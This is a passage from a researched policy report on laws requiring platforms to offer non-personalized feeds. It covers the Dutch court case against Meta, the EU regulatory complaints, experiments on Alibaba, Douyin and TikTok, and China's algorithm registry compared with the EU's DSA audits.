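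The Dutch election took place the next day, so the case had no effect on the feeds people saw before they voted. Even so, Meta finished the work faster than it had first predicted. It told the court that it had made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the first ruling. Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026) describes a feed that shows only posts from accounts the user follows, in chronological order, and stays in place once selected.

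About 4% of users did not get the redesign. Meta said they would have to wait until mid-March while it looked for bugs. If the share was the same on both apps, that was roughly 400,000 people on Facebook and 330,000 on Instagram.

Bits of Freedom also found it hard to check what Meta had done. In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), Zenger writes that the group tested the apps repeatedly for months, with help from users and technical experts. Meta often shows different groups of users different versions of a screen to see which works best, so when a tester saw the old design, it could be an experiment, a bug, the slow rollout or a failure to comply. By late August the group had concluded that Meta seemed to be following all of the court's orders, but it was still in talks about whether Meta had done so on time.

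### The appeal and the Supreme Court

Bits of Freedom (2026) says Meta withdrew all of its substantive objections one working day before the appeal hearing in January. Meta still denied any breach of the DSA but said it would argue this in separate, full proceedings. The appeal was therefore mainly about urgency, deadlines and money.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) ruled on 10 March that the case was still urgent after the election because it concerned people's freedom to gather information. It also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old limit in 50 days, after which further delay would have added no further penalty. It would take 100 days to reach the new one.

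Bits of Freedom also argued that many people wouldn't understand the small "v" that opens the list of feeds, next to "For You" in Instagram's iPhone app. The court disagreed, finding it plausible that users recognize the "v" as the usual symbol for a drop-down menu. So a switch can be "directly and easily accessible" without a label in words.

Bits of Freedom and European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital rights groups, quote the appeal court as referring to Meta's "continuing unlawful conduct", but the judgment has "(alleged)" before that phrase. The judges did not re-examine whether Meta had broken the law, because Meta had withdrawn its objections. The finding that a non-profiled option must last still comes from a single court in a preliminary procedure.

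The appeal ruling did not end the dispute. In *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*, Sterling (2026) reported that Meta was confident of its compliance and would bring its "full scale" proceedings. By May, Meta had also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, where it was still pending in late August. That court checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and does not reconsider the facts. Fabbri warns that a ruling for Meta could bring back the old feeds in the Netherlands. The Dutch government noted in an answer to parliament, published in Officiële Bekendmakingen, that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the DSA means.

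### The Irish investigations

Only a regulator can extend the Dutch result to the whole EU in one step. In May 2026, 13 months after the original complaint, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened separate investigations into Facebook and Instagram. According to its *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026), the investigations will examine whether users can easily choose and change their feed, and whether the apps manipulate people away from the one that isn't based on profiling.

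Meta, quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over ‘dark patterns’*, denied breaching the DSA and said it had announced a non-profiling option in 2023. This doesn't answer the complaint, which is about whether people can find the option and keep using it. In July, Meta asked a court to halt both investigations, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026).

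Carolan (2026) estimates in *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe* that an Irish fine could reach $12 billion for each violation, much more than the Dutch penalty. But Carolan notes that the first enforcement action under the DSA, against X, came about two years after the Commission began assessing the company. The Dutch case took only about four months from summons to redesign, but it covered one country.

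### YouTube's empty home page

EDRi brought a similar complaint against YouTube in March 2026, this time to Belgium's DSA regulator. *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) is based on tests of YouTube's website and Android app that February. YouTube has no separate switch for the non-profiled option. Users get it only by turning off YouTube History, the record of what they have watched, which many people use to find videos again.

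Turning off YouTube history takes at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app. EDRi found no screen in the process that mentions a non-profiled option, so people have to know already that turning off their history has this effect. New users can decline to save their history when they open an account, but YouTube doesn't mention the effect there either. Instead, it warns that the change "may limit or disable more personalised experiences across Google services". EDRi also says that users lose their existing history, but it describes the setting as a "pause", so it's unclear whether YouTube deletes old records or only stops adding to them.

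After these steps, the home page shows no videos, only a prompt to turn the history back on, which takes two clicks. EDRi argues that the prompt breaks Article 25 because it asks people to reconsider their choice at every visit.

The empty page is also the basis of EDRi's claim under Article 38. Google could argue that a page without recommendations has no recommender system and so needs no non-profiled option. The Amsterdam ruling weighs against this argument, though it doesn't bind a Belgian regulator. The judge required a non-profiled version of Facebook Reels and did not accept search as a substitute. The argument might succeed in China, where a company may simply switch recommendations off.

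EDRi notes that even with the history off, YouTube still recommends videos next to the one the user is watching. It presumes that these recommendations are not based on profiling, which an outsider can't easily verify. If EDRi is right, YouTube already has a way to fill the home page without profiling. EDRi suggests filling it with popular videos, or the ones other users have watched most in the past hour, day or week. It also wants a menu at the top of the page, separate from the history setting, and cites LinkedIn as a good example because its feed lets users choose between "Most relevant first" and "Most recent first".

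EDRi is an advocacy group arguing against Google, but anyone with an account can repeat its count of the steps. EDRi infers from Google's interest in selling advertising that the design is meant to keep people on the feed based on profiling.

### Four tests of a working switch

These disputes suggest four tests for a switch. Existing law supports some of them much better than others.

| Test | How to check it | Support in EU law | Support in the 2022 Provisions |
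|---|---|---|---|
| It is easy to find | Count the steps from the feed to the switch, and the steps back | Art. 27(3) and the Amsterdam ruling | Art. 17 requires a "convenient" option |
| It lasts | Close and reopen the app, and move between its sections | The Amsterdam ruling | Nothing explicit |
| It works on every surface | List each screen that ranks content and try the switch there | Art. 38 and the Amsterdam ruling | Nothing explicit |
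| It costs no unrelated functions | Compare what the user can do before and after | No court decision in the Dutch case; part of EDRi's complaint | Nothing explicit |

A switch can pass one of these tests and fail another. Instagram's iPhone app had an accessible switch on its home screen, but the app didn't keep the user's choice. Regulators would miss this problem if they checked only whether a switch exists or whether people can find it.

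There is no agreement on how many steps make a switch hard to find. Fabbri notes that the Commission has not published an official interpretation of Article 27(3), so companies, auditors and courts each have to decide for themselves. Comparing the steps needed to opt out with those needed to opt back in avoids part of this problem. Five steps may be normal for a setting, but if opting out takes five and opting back in takes two, that suggests the company wants people to stay opted in.

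DLA Piper expects that any platform offering a choice of feeds, not just the largest ones, will have to remember what the user picked. The Dutch order requires the choice to carry over between sections and sessions but doesn't mention the user's other devices. EDRi wants YouTube to apply one choice to all of a user's devices, so that turning profiling off on a phone also turns it off on a laptop.

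The test about unrelated functions is the hardest to apply, because some loss is unavoidable. A feed that ignores someone's interests will usually be less relevant to them. It is reasonable to ask whether the company could provide the function without using the profile to choose content. Instagram doesn't need a profile to open someone's messages, and YouTube can keep a list of watched videos without using it to pick new ones. Zhihu and YouTube also didn't need a profile to fill their empty pages, because Zhihu had its Hot List and YouTube has popular videos.

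## How many people switch personalization off, and what changes when they do?

There seems to be no public figure for how many people in the EU or China have turned personalization off. Platforms presumably know, because they have to store each user's setting. The European Commission apparently did not know when it put out a tender in August 2025, about two years after the largest platforms first had to offer a non-profiled option. Fabbri reports that the Commission wanted to learn how often people switch to this option, among other things. DG CONNECT's *User observations on usage of recommender systems*, the notice for what appears to be the same contract, lists a value of €250,000 and describes surveys and observation of a representative panel of users.

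Even a reliable figure would be hard to interpret. Many people who dislike profiling might leave it on to avoid the empty YouTube home page that EDRi complained about. Meta's redesign for Dutch users could be a better test, because Belgian users kept the old design. If Meta published the share of people using the chronological feed in each country, the difference would give a rough idea of how much the design of the switch matters.

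### What people say they would choose

Surveys are the best substitute for now. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) reports a late-2022 survey of 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. It asked how they would like their social media feeds to work. 37.8% wanted recommendations based on what they had watched or read before, 18.1% wanted ones based on the choices of similar users, 19.4% preferred to see content in random order, and 24.7% didn't know. Among those who gave a preference, about a quarter chose random order, the option without personalization.

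This could understate demand, because random order was the only alternative offered. More people would probably like a chronological feed of accounts they follow. The survey could also overstate demand, because picking an answer takes little effort and respondents did not have to live with the result. Germans, the only EU respondents, were the most willing to give up personalization. People who knew more about how platforms use algorithms, or who worried more about privacy, were also more willing. Heavy users of social media were slightly less willing.

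A 2024 YouGov poll of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland seems to show much stronger opposition to profiling. According to People vs Big Tech (2024), the campaign group that commissioned the poll, 61% wanted companies to stop profiling people by default, and only 9% opposed this. But the question offered an attractive alternative, a feed based on what users choose to see. It also asked about the default for everyone, and someone can want profiling to be off by default and still turn it on for their own account.

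Many people may never consider switching personalization off. The Lisbon Council's *Attitudes towards social media algorithms* summarizes a 2025 survey of 3,351 people in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain, in which 42% said they did not notice algorithms shaping their feeds. These people have little reason to look for a switch, so actual uptake is probably well below the 19.4% who chose a random feed, at least where the switch is hard to find.

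### A ban, a payment and a free choice

Experiments on switching personalization off can measure three different things, depending on who switches and why. A ban affects everyone, including people who like their feed as it is. Payment brings in people who wouldn't bother to switch for free but would for a little money. When switching is voluntary and unpaid, only people who want to switch do so.

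People who choose to turn personalization off might benefit more than the average user if they are struggling with overuse. They might also change less, since the six-country survey suggests that they tend to be lighter users. Either way, the effect on the whole population depends on how many people turn it off. If 5% of an app's users did so and each then spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, average use would fall by only one minute a day.

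### Removing personalization for everyone: the Alibaba trial

The closest thing to a test of a ban on using personal data in recommendations took place on Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2021) simulated such a ban for home-page recommendations, using a random sample of 555,800 customers. According to a summary by USC Marshall (2023), the business school where Sun worked at the time, half the customers kept a home page that used their demographics and their browsing, clicking and purchase histories, while the other half got recommendations that ignored this data.

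The effects were very large. According to CKGSB (2024), the Chinese business school that Sun later joined, the rate at which customers clicked on recommendations fell by 75.3% and the number of transactions by 86%. Small sellers lost more than leading ones:

| Sellers | Change in page views | Change in value of sales |
|---|---|---|
| All | −33.6% | −81.1% |
| Small and medium-sized | −54% | −90% |
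| Leading | −27% | −79% |

Without personalization, a small seller would keep less than half as much of its sales as a leading seller, 100 yuan of every 1,000 compared with 210. According to USC Marshall's summary, the change did not significantly affect large merchants. That is hard to reconcile with a 79% drop for leading sellers, but small sellers did worst in both summaries and in the abstract of the final version of *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, published in *Management Science*.

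The main reason seems to be that the system fell back on bestsellers. With personal data, the home page showed about 4 million different products across all customers. Without it, the number fell to around 280,000, and 1,000 products from leading brands took up 90% of the recommendation slots. A shop selling left-handed kitchen tools can do well if the platform shows them to left-handed cooks, but its products will rarely appear in recommendations meant for everyone.

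Browsing and purchases fell most among women, newer customers and people in smaller cities and towns. CKGSB adds that the change hurt customers with low purchasing power. Newer customers may rely more on the home page because they don't yet know where else to look, which could explain why they were among the most affected even though the platform has less data about them.

CKGSB's summary doesn't specify whether the 81% drop covers everything these customers bought on Alibaba or only purchases that began with a home-page recommendation. The second seems more likely, since customers could still search for what they needed. Someone who needs a kettle, for example, will probably buy one even if the home page shows only phones. The figure therefore doesn't show that a ban would cut all online shopping by 81%. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats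 search and recommendation as two channels through which people find products, and studies how the quality of one affects use of the other.

The trial also tested only one replacement for personalization. Alibaba might have reduced the damage by mixing in more products from small sellers or letting customers pick categories. The experiment also changed the home page for only a small share of Alibaba's customers. Under a real ban, sellers would have a reason to adapt, for example by improving how their products appear in search, and customers might learn to search more.

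Three of the five authors worked at Alibaba, which had an obvious interest in showing that data regulation is expensive. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the two groups fairly trustworthy. The company's influence over what to test and measure is more of a concern. The published results cover clicks and sales, but not whether customers regretted buying less or were glad to have more privacy.

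### Paying people to give up their Douyin feed

The experiments on video apps measured more of the possible benefits to users. A team mostly at Peking University has registered two four-week trials on Douyin. The first, *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022), had a target of about 75 people in each of three groups. One group used Douyin normally, another logged out of their accounts so that, in the researchers' words, "the algorithm stops working", and the third stopped using Douyin. The second, *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao, 2025), repeated this design in the winter of 2024–25 with a target of 250 people per group.

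Under the plan for the second trial, Gao, Gao and colleagues' *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, participants earned an extra 10 yuan (about €1.20) for each week they stayed logged out or off the app. A program checked eight times a day whether their accounts were online. Participants also uploaded weekly screenshots of their phones' screen-time records, so the researchers didn't have to rely on people's memories of how long they had watched.

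The abstract of *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* reports the results without effect sizes. After the four weeks ended, people who had gone without personalization used Douyin significantly less than the control group. They also reported working or studying more efficiently and had a more negative attitude toward the app. People who had given up Douyin completely did not significantly change their use afterwards, and their mental health was worse. Neither treatment changed cognitive ability or political polarization.

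The abstract doesn't specify which trial it describes, but it is probably the smaller one. The second trial ended in 2025, and the team was already citing its own 2024 paper to claim that turning personalization off can reduce overuse. With about 75 people per group, a real effect on mental health or polarization could easily go undetected.

The lasting drop in use has at least two possible explanations. People may have broken a habit, or Douyin's profile of them may have become out of date during the four weeks, making the feed less attractive when they logged back in. The plan for the second trial includes asking participants whether the recommendations got worse after the first month. The group that quit Douyin also left its profiles unused for four weeks, but its use didn't drop significantly afterwards, which is some evidence for the habit explanation. However, a significant result in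 one small group and not in another doesn't prove that the two groups differed.

Logging out also differs from using the switch that Chinese law requires. Guests can't easily keep up with the accounts they follow or take part in discussions, and may have watched less for that reason. People who use the switch can stay logged in, so they might cut back less.

### Less personal TikTok feeds

Two European studies looked at less personalized TikTok feeds without asking people to log out. *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), from the University of Amsterdam, followed 88 TikTok users for two weeks. They used their normal feed in the first week and a less personalized one in the second, while answering daily surveys and sending screenshots of their usage data. In the second week, they opened TikTok less often and spent less time on it. They had more control over their use but enjoyed it less.

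All participants had the personalized week first, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the feed from the effect of time. People who report on their TikTok use every day may start to cut down anyway, and a deadline or a sunny weekend in the second week would also reduce their use. Giving half the participants the less personal feed first would have addressed this, though a week without personalization might have affected the week that followed.

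Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What TikTok Personalization Reveals About Human-AI Interaction*, report a larger experiment with 612 people in the EU. Turning personalization off for two weeks significantly reduced problematic use of TikTok. It had no measurable effect on mental health or on affective polarization (dislike of people on the other political side). Participants also felt that the algorithm adapted less to their preferences.

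A conference talk, *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes what appears to be the same experiment at an earlier stage. The experiment had a control group that used TikTok as normal, which makes it stronger evidence than the study of 88 users. The talk reports 700 participants, so roughly one in eight may have dropped out or been excluded. If the people who most disliked the new feed left, the results could be too favorable. Two weeks may also be too short for any effect on mental health or political attitudes to appear.

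A smaller Chinese study suggests that the first few days without personalization can be unpleasant. *The Impact of Personalized Content Recommendation Close on Continuous Use Intention* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2023) followed 53 long-term social media users for three days after they turned personalization off. They found the content worse and more repetitive, felt anxious and worn out, and became less willing to keep using the apps. The researchers interpret this partly as a withdrawal reaction and recommend offering several levels of personalization. A simpler explanation is that the feed was bad, as Zhihu's was in March 2022. Three days is too short to tell whether people would have adjusted.

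It is hard to tell from any of these studies whether people used an app less because they had more self-control or because the app was more boring. Less use is not a benefit if the app simply got worse. The findings on self-regulation and problematic use are therefore more informative than the drop in minutes, though participants rated themselves and knew which feed they had.

Gong and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of algorithm and digital addiction on human capital accumulation*, registered a trial in which they planned to assign about 900 Chinese students to one of four groups for the month before their final exams: personalization off, a compulsory time limit, both, or neither. If turning personalization off improves grades only as much as an equal cut in screen time does, the benefit probably comes from the time saved. If it improves them more, the content of the feed matters too.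 The trial also records time spent on other apps, which would show whether students who leave one feed move to another. The registry lists no results yet.

### What people do without payment

*How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025) is a registered trial designed to measure how many people turn personalization off when told about the option. The researchers planned to recruit 1,200 Douyin users and divide them equally among three groups. Two groups would get one message about how turning personalization off can help prevent overuse and another about how it can broaden the information people see. These messages would arrive a week apart, in opposite orders for the two groups, so that the researchers could compare their effects. The control group would get unrelated messages of similar length.

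Participants would then upload screenshots of the actual setting. A follow-up survey four weeks after the main study would help show how many people had switched back and why, for instance because they had underestimated how much they would miss the old feed or had given in to momentary temptation. The design can reliably detect a difference of about ten percentage points between groups, and a smaller one if few people switch. The registry listed no results as of April 2026, so it's still unknown how many people will switch when they know about the option and aren't paid to use it.

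The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) describes a related experiment on screen time, which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran with 1,933 people. They offered some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their social media use over three weeks. Others got a tool for setting their own daily limit on each app, which they usually could not override immediately. Setting a limit was optional, so people's use of the tool is a better guide to what they want for themselves than their response to the payment.

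According to The Hamilton Project, participants were willing to pay to keep the tool that limited their social media use after the experiment ended. Cutting down also modestly improved well-being and reduced behaviors associated with addiction, such as losing sleep or using apps for longer than intended. This suggests that people spend at least somewhat more time on social media than they want to. A personalization switch may not work as well, because a user can usually undo it in a few seconds, whereas the limit was hard to override in a weak moment.

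### How well "Not Interested" works

Some people want to remove one topic from their personalized feed without giving up the whole feed. Kaplan and colleagues tested this weaker form of control with their automated TikTok accounts. In a preliminary test with cooking, accounts that kept watching cooking videos got a feed in which 30.5% of videos were about cooking. The share was 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked each one "Not Interested", which was not significantly different from the share in a feed with no history.

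At 4.75%, an account would see only nine or ten cooking videos in a batch of 200, so removing most of the topic took about ten uses of the "Not Interested" button. That is a reasonable effort for someone who knows where the button is. Across the 15 main runs, the button worked better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five.

The table gives the topic's share of the feed while the accounts were first building an interest in it, and how often it came back later. The researchers counted a relapse when an account that had resumed watching the topic saw significantly more of it than a copy that was still rejecting it.

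| Topic | Share of feed with no history | Share after showing interest | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The accounts had gone back to watching the topic, and a feed that follows its user's behavior should respond, so these relapses don't prove that TikTok ignores its users. But for someone trying to stop gambling, a few evenings of watching gambling videos could undo weeks of pressing the button. A lasting setting, such as China's right to delete a tag, could help more if the platform also stopped relearning the interest.

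Automated accounts also behave more consistently than people. They rejected every video that their software recognized as being about one topic, and never liked or shared anything. Kaplan and colleagues accept that real users may get weaker results, and many users complain that the button doesn't work. The measured drop and the complaints could both be accurate. A cut from 30.5% to 4.75% is large, but a person recovering from an eating disorder may find even one extreme dieting video in 20 too many.

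### Weighing the costs against the gains

The best evidence that turning personalization off does harm comes from shopping, and the best evidence that it helps comes from short videos. The Alibaba trial didn't measure self-control, and the published results of the video experiments don't cover small creators, who may depend on personalization just as small sellers do. So it is risky to weigh an 81% fall in sales against a drop in problematic TikTok use as if both were effects of the same policy. The same person may be better off turning personalization off on TikTok but leaving it on when shopping.

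A ban on personalization looks hard to justify on this evidence. It would make feeds less relevant for everyone and put small sellers at a disadvantage, while improving self-control mainly for people who struggle with overuse. The experiments also found no improvement in mental health or polarization, two of the main harms critics attribute to personalized feeds.

A voluntary switch avoids most of these losses. If 5% of Alibaba's customers turned personalization off, and they spent and reacted like the people in the trial, small sellers would lose about 4.5% of the affected sales, instead of the 90% they would lose if it were off for everyone. Customers who missed their old recommendations could turn them back on. But the people who would gain most from the switch are those who find the feed hard to resist, so they may not turn personalization off or keep it off.

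Turning personalization off by default would fall in between, because people who valued it could still turn it on. In the YouGov poll, 61% of people supported this policy, which would also reach users who don't know that an algorithm is choosing for them. But none of these experiments tested it. The losses to small sellers could be close to those in the Alibaba trial or much smaller, depending on how many customers turned personalization back on.

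## What have China's registry and the EU's disclosures and audits revealed?

Most of the evidence on what personalization does comes from companies' own trials or from studies of recruited or simulated users. China's algorithm registry and the EU's disclosures and audits should add information about how the systems work and whether they follow the law. China collects this information mainly for officials, while the EU makes companies publish some of it and pay outside auditors to check their compliance.

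### Who has to file in China

Under the 2022 Provisions, a service must file if it can shape public opinion or mobilize people. An earlier CAC rule on security assessments defines which services those are. *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, by Wang and Yang, two lawyers at the firm Guantao, quotes the rule's list, which covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, livestreaming, mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one) and similar services, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilize people for a particular activity.

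This rule covers a company even if it only adds one of these functions to another product, so a shopping app with a short-video page may have to file. Wang and Yang advise companies to read the definition broadly and assume that any information service for the public may count. The filing duty therefore reaches far more companies than the EU's audits, which apply only to very large platforms.

An official guide from the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists the four main documents that a company submits:

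- a signed letter of commitment
- a statement of how the company carries out its responsibility for algorithm security
- a self-assessment of the algorithm's security
- the text that the company proposes to make public

### What the CAC receives and what the public sees

The CAC published its first 30 filings in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022), Sheehan and Du of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, compared these public entries with the registry's instruction manual for companies.

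Each public entry was usually a single page with six short answers, under headings such as "Algorithm Operating Mechanism". The social network Weibo, for example, described how it ranks its "hot search" list of popular topics. Written as a formula, the description is:

score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Suppose one topic has popularity scores of 50, 30 and 20 and a coefficient of 1.2, while another has scores of 50, 40 and 20 and a coefficient of 1. The first gets 120 and the second 110, so the coefficient moves the less popular topic above the more popular one. Weibo's entry doesn't explain how it calculates the coefficient or measures each kind of popularity. Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about this algorithm could have roughly guessed the description.

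The manual showed that the CAC receives much more. Companies have to name each data set they used to train the model, whether open-source or their own, and give its source. They must also state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information, and upload the security self-assessment as a PDF. Other pages of the form cover the algorithm's "strategy" and how the company prevents risks, but the manual didn't show the questions on those pages.

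Sheehan and Du concluded that filing apparently did not give the Chinese government direct access to companies' algorithms or code, contrary to what some observers had assumed. They relied on screenshots of blank forms, which show what the CAC asks for but not how fully companies answer. The screenshots don't show whether a self-assessment is a careful study of the risks or a few pages of reassurance.

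The gap between the official and public versions seems to have persisted. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026), which compares China's register with the UK's, found that companies still submit extensive technical data while the public gets only high-level summaries, such as the algorithm's category, purpose and filing number. It also found that the CAC has separate self-assessment templates for different types of algorithm, with those for recommendation and ranking systems focusing on bias, manipulation and user autonomy, and those for generative AI on national security, misinformation and harmful outputs.

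A video app has to tell the CAC something about how it avoids manipulating its users, but those users can't read the answer. They can find out which company runs an algorithm and its general purpose, but not enough to understand why a particular video appeared or to check whether the "off" switch works as the company claims.

Chinese scholars have criticized this too. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues that the registry lacks a proper mechanism for public disclosure and that it is unclear how much companies must file. Lawyers also disagree about what kind of administrative act a filing is, which Liu says makes the system harder to implement.

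### From feeds to chatbots

The CAC soon extended the registry beyond feeds. China's rules on "deep synthesis" cover technology that generates or edits text, images, audio and video, including deepfakes. Article 19 applies the filing procedure for recommendation algorithms to these services. The procedure also covers "technical supporters", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*, so a company that sells face-swapping software to other apps has to file even if it has no app of its own.

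China's first list of synthetic-media algorithms, in June 2023, had 41 entries. According to the South China Morning Post, the four lists from February to August 2024 had 266, 394, 492 and 487, or 1,639 in total. The newspaper calls them "whitelists" and reports that app stores in China may remove an app whose maker fails to register its algorithm. Registration is formally not a license, but it may work much like one for a company that depends on app stores.

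Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement for generative AI services. The provider files its algorithm with the national CAC, as a video app would, and separately files the service with the CAC's provincial office, which passes the documents to the national level. An app that only calls another company's filed model through an API (a connection between programs) can register with the local office instead. A travel company that builds a trip-planning chatbot on a larger company's filed model would normally register this way.

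The numbers have grown quickly. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Apps and functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
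| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These totals don't include recommendation algorithms, for which there seems to be no current public count. Foreign companies file too. A July 2026 list of new filings included Apple Intelligence among seven AI services that run on phones, according to Sina's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026).

On 9 November 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) closed its original online system for filing algorithms and opened a new one that also takes filings for generative AI, synthetic media and blockchain services. Its announcement, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026), presents the change as a convenience for companies and for members of the public looking up filings. It does not mention publishing more of what companies submit.

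### Has a filing led to a correction or refusal?

There seems to be no published case of the CAC refusing to register a recommendation algorithm, or ordering a company to change one, because of what the company filed. The CAC publishes lists of successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies failed, withdrew or had to revise their documents first. Officials may well ask for changes in private. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based on interviews from April to June 2024, describes procedures that were poorly formalized and constantly changing, and some of its sources contradicted each other.

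Most of the publicly reported penalties are for companies that skip the procedure. In April 2026, the CAC began a campaign against AI products that broke its rules, including those with unregistered large models or inadequate security checks. Wang Xuemei (2026) reported in *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne*, on the state-run site China.org.cn, that the first phase removed more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, but did not specify how many had failed to register. The CAC also published ten enforcement cases in September 2025, one of which involved the safety assessment for synthetic media, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*.

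This evidence shows that failing to file can hurt a company, but not that the CAC uses the contents of filings to improve algorithms. The November 2026 notice gives one small reason to doubt that it does. In September and October, only one generative AI service changed its filed information, although more than a thousand were on the list and developers often update their models. Either many companies don't report changes, or the filing records so little about each model that most updates don't affect it.

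A critic could conclude that filing is a formality. The documents are mostly the company's own account, and the official test in the 2022 Provisions is whether they are complete. In 2022, the CAC may also have lacked the expertise to judge them. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff had to use metaphors and simple terms to explain their algorithms to CAC officials.

Sheehan and Du reply that regulators have to start somewhere. Before the registry, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". They can learn from even thin filings which systems are influential, what information is missing and what to demand next. Filing also links each algorithm to a named company, so officials know whom to contact when something goes wrong. Sheehan and Du compare this with China's early attempts to control the internet, which many people dismissed as futile until the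 government had learned enough to tighten its controls.

The registry's later history gives this reply some support. The CAC did not need a new procedure for synthetic media or generative AI, and filing numbers have made other checks easier. Apps that use generative AI must now display the model's name and its filing or registration number, and Huawei's app store now checks whether generative AI services are registered. These administrative gains make it easier to find a company and remove its product, but they might have little effect on whether its feed serves people well.

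### What an EU disclosure tells users

How much users learn from an Article 27 disclosure depends on what the platform counts as a "main parameter" of its recommender system. TikTok defined main parameters for its auditor as "broad categories of signals that inform recommender systems", according to *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's analysis of the first audits. TikTok named three categories: user information, content information and interaction information. It also pointed to a Help Center article informing users that how they use the app affects what they see.

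This is accurate but very general. If TikTok gave likes more weight and watch time less, many users' feeds would change, but the three-category description could stay the same because both signals are interaction information. Weibo's entry in the Chinese registry is arguably a little more informative, because it shows how the signals fit together. Neither description would let a reader predict which of two items will rank higher.

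TikTok also took a narrow view of Article 27's requirement to explain the options that let users "modify or influence" the main parameters. It counted only tools or features that do more than ordinary use of the app, which already shapes the feed. It excluded filters that keep certain content out of the feed, general settings such as language, and the non-profiled option. TikTok reasoned that a filter only shrinks the pool of videos from which the system chooses, though a user might reasonably think that this influences the recommendations.

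Other platforms used different definitions. Pinterest largely repeated the DSA's wording, Snap chose the "primary factors determining output", and Google and X gave their auditors no definition. The institute recommends a definition that covers input data, values and weights. This would make the disclosures much easier to compare. However, a full list of weights would be hard for most users to understand, and a company might have to update it often.

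A more basic problem is that explanations of individual recommendations may be wrong. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia, cites a test of the reasons TikTok displayed for recommending a video. "You commented on similar videos" appeared on 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. A user could not tell whether a more plausible explanation was any more accurate.

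### What counts as "directly and easily accessible"

Article 27(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the control that lets users choose a feed to be "directly and easily accessible". The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that platforms gave their auditors very different definitions of this phrase. The auditors then checked the control in different ways.

| Platform | Definition given to the auditor | How the auditor checked the control |
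|---|---|---|
| Facebook | "Intuitive, reliable, and easy-to-find entry-points" | Questioned managers and judged access to be easy, without describing a test |
| Pinterest | A pop-up at first, then two clicks through the settings | Confirmed access and checked that opting out of profiling affected the parameters |
| Snap | Visible, and "available to all users" | Inspected the code and internal documents |
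| TikTok | Reachable from the main part of the feed, or by an intuitive click; the definition of "easily" is redacted | Walked through the feature and examined its design |
| YouTube | None | Looked at screenshots and code, and compared recommendations before and after a change |
| X | None | Read public and internal documents; some details are redacted |

An auditor who checks a platform against the platform's own definition may reach a correct conclusion from which users learn little. For instance, "available to all users" is a poor test of whether a control is easy to reach, because a control at the bottom of a long menu also passes. Pinterest's definition is a better test because an outsider can count the clicks.

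Ernst & Young (EY), which audited Facebook, acknowledged that the company had to interpret many of the DSA's legal duties itself before anyone could test compliance with them. Some variation was also inevitable in the first round of audits, and a single definition for every service might have been too rigid. But platforms routinely test how users respond to small design changes, and the institute found no sign that auditors had used this research to decide whether people could find the control.

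The institute considers YouTube's audit the most robust because the auditor compared the system's output before and after a user changed the settings. This is better than only reading policies, but it can miss that the alternative offered to users is bad. EDRi later complained that turning off YouTube's history leaves the home page empty, a result that would pass a test of only whether the recommendations had changed.

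### What the auditors checked, and what they missed

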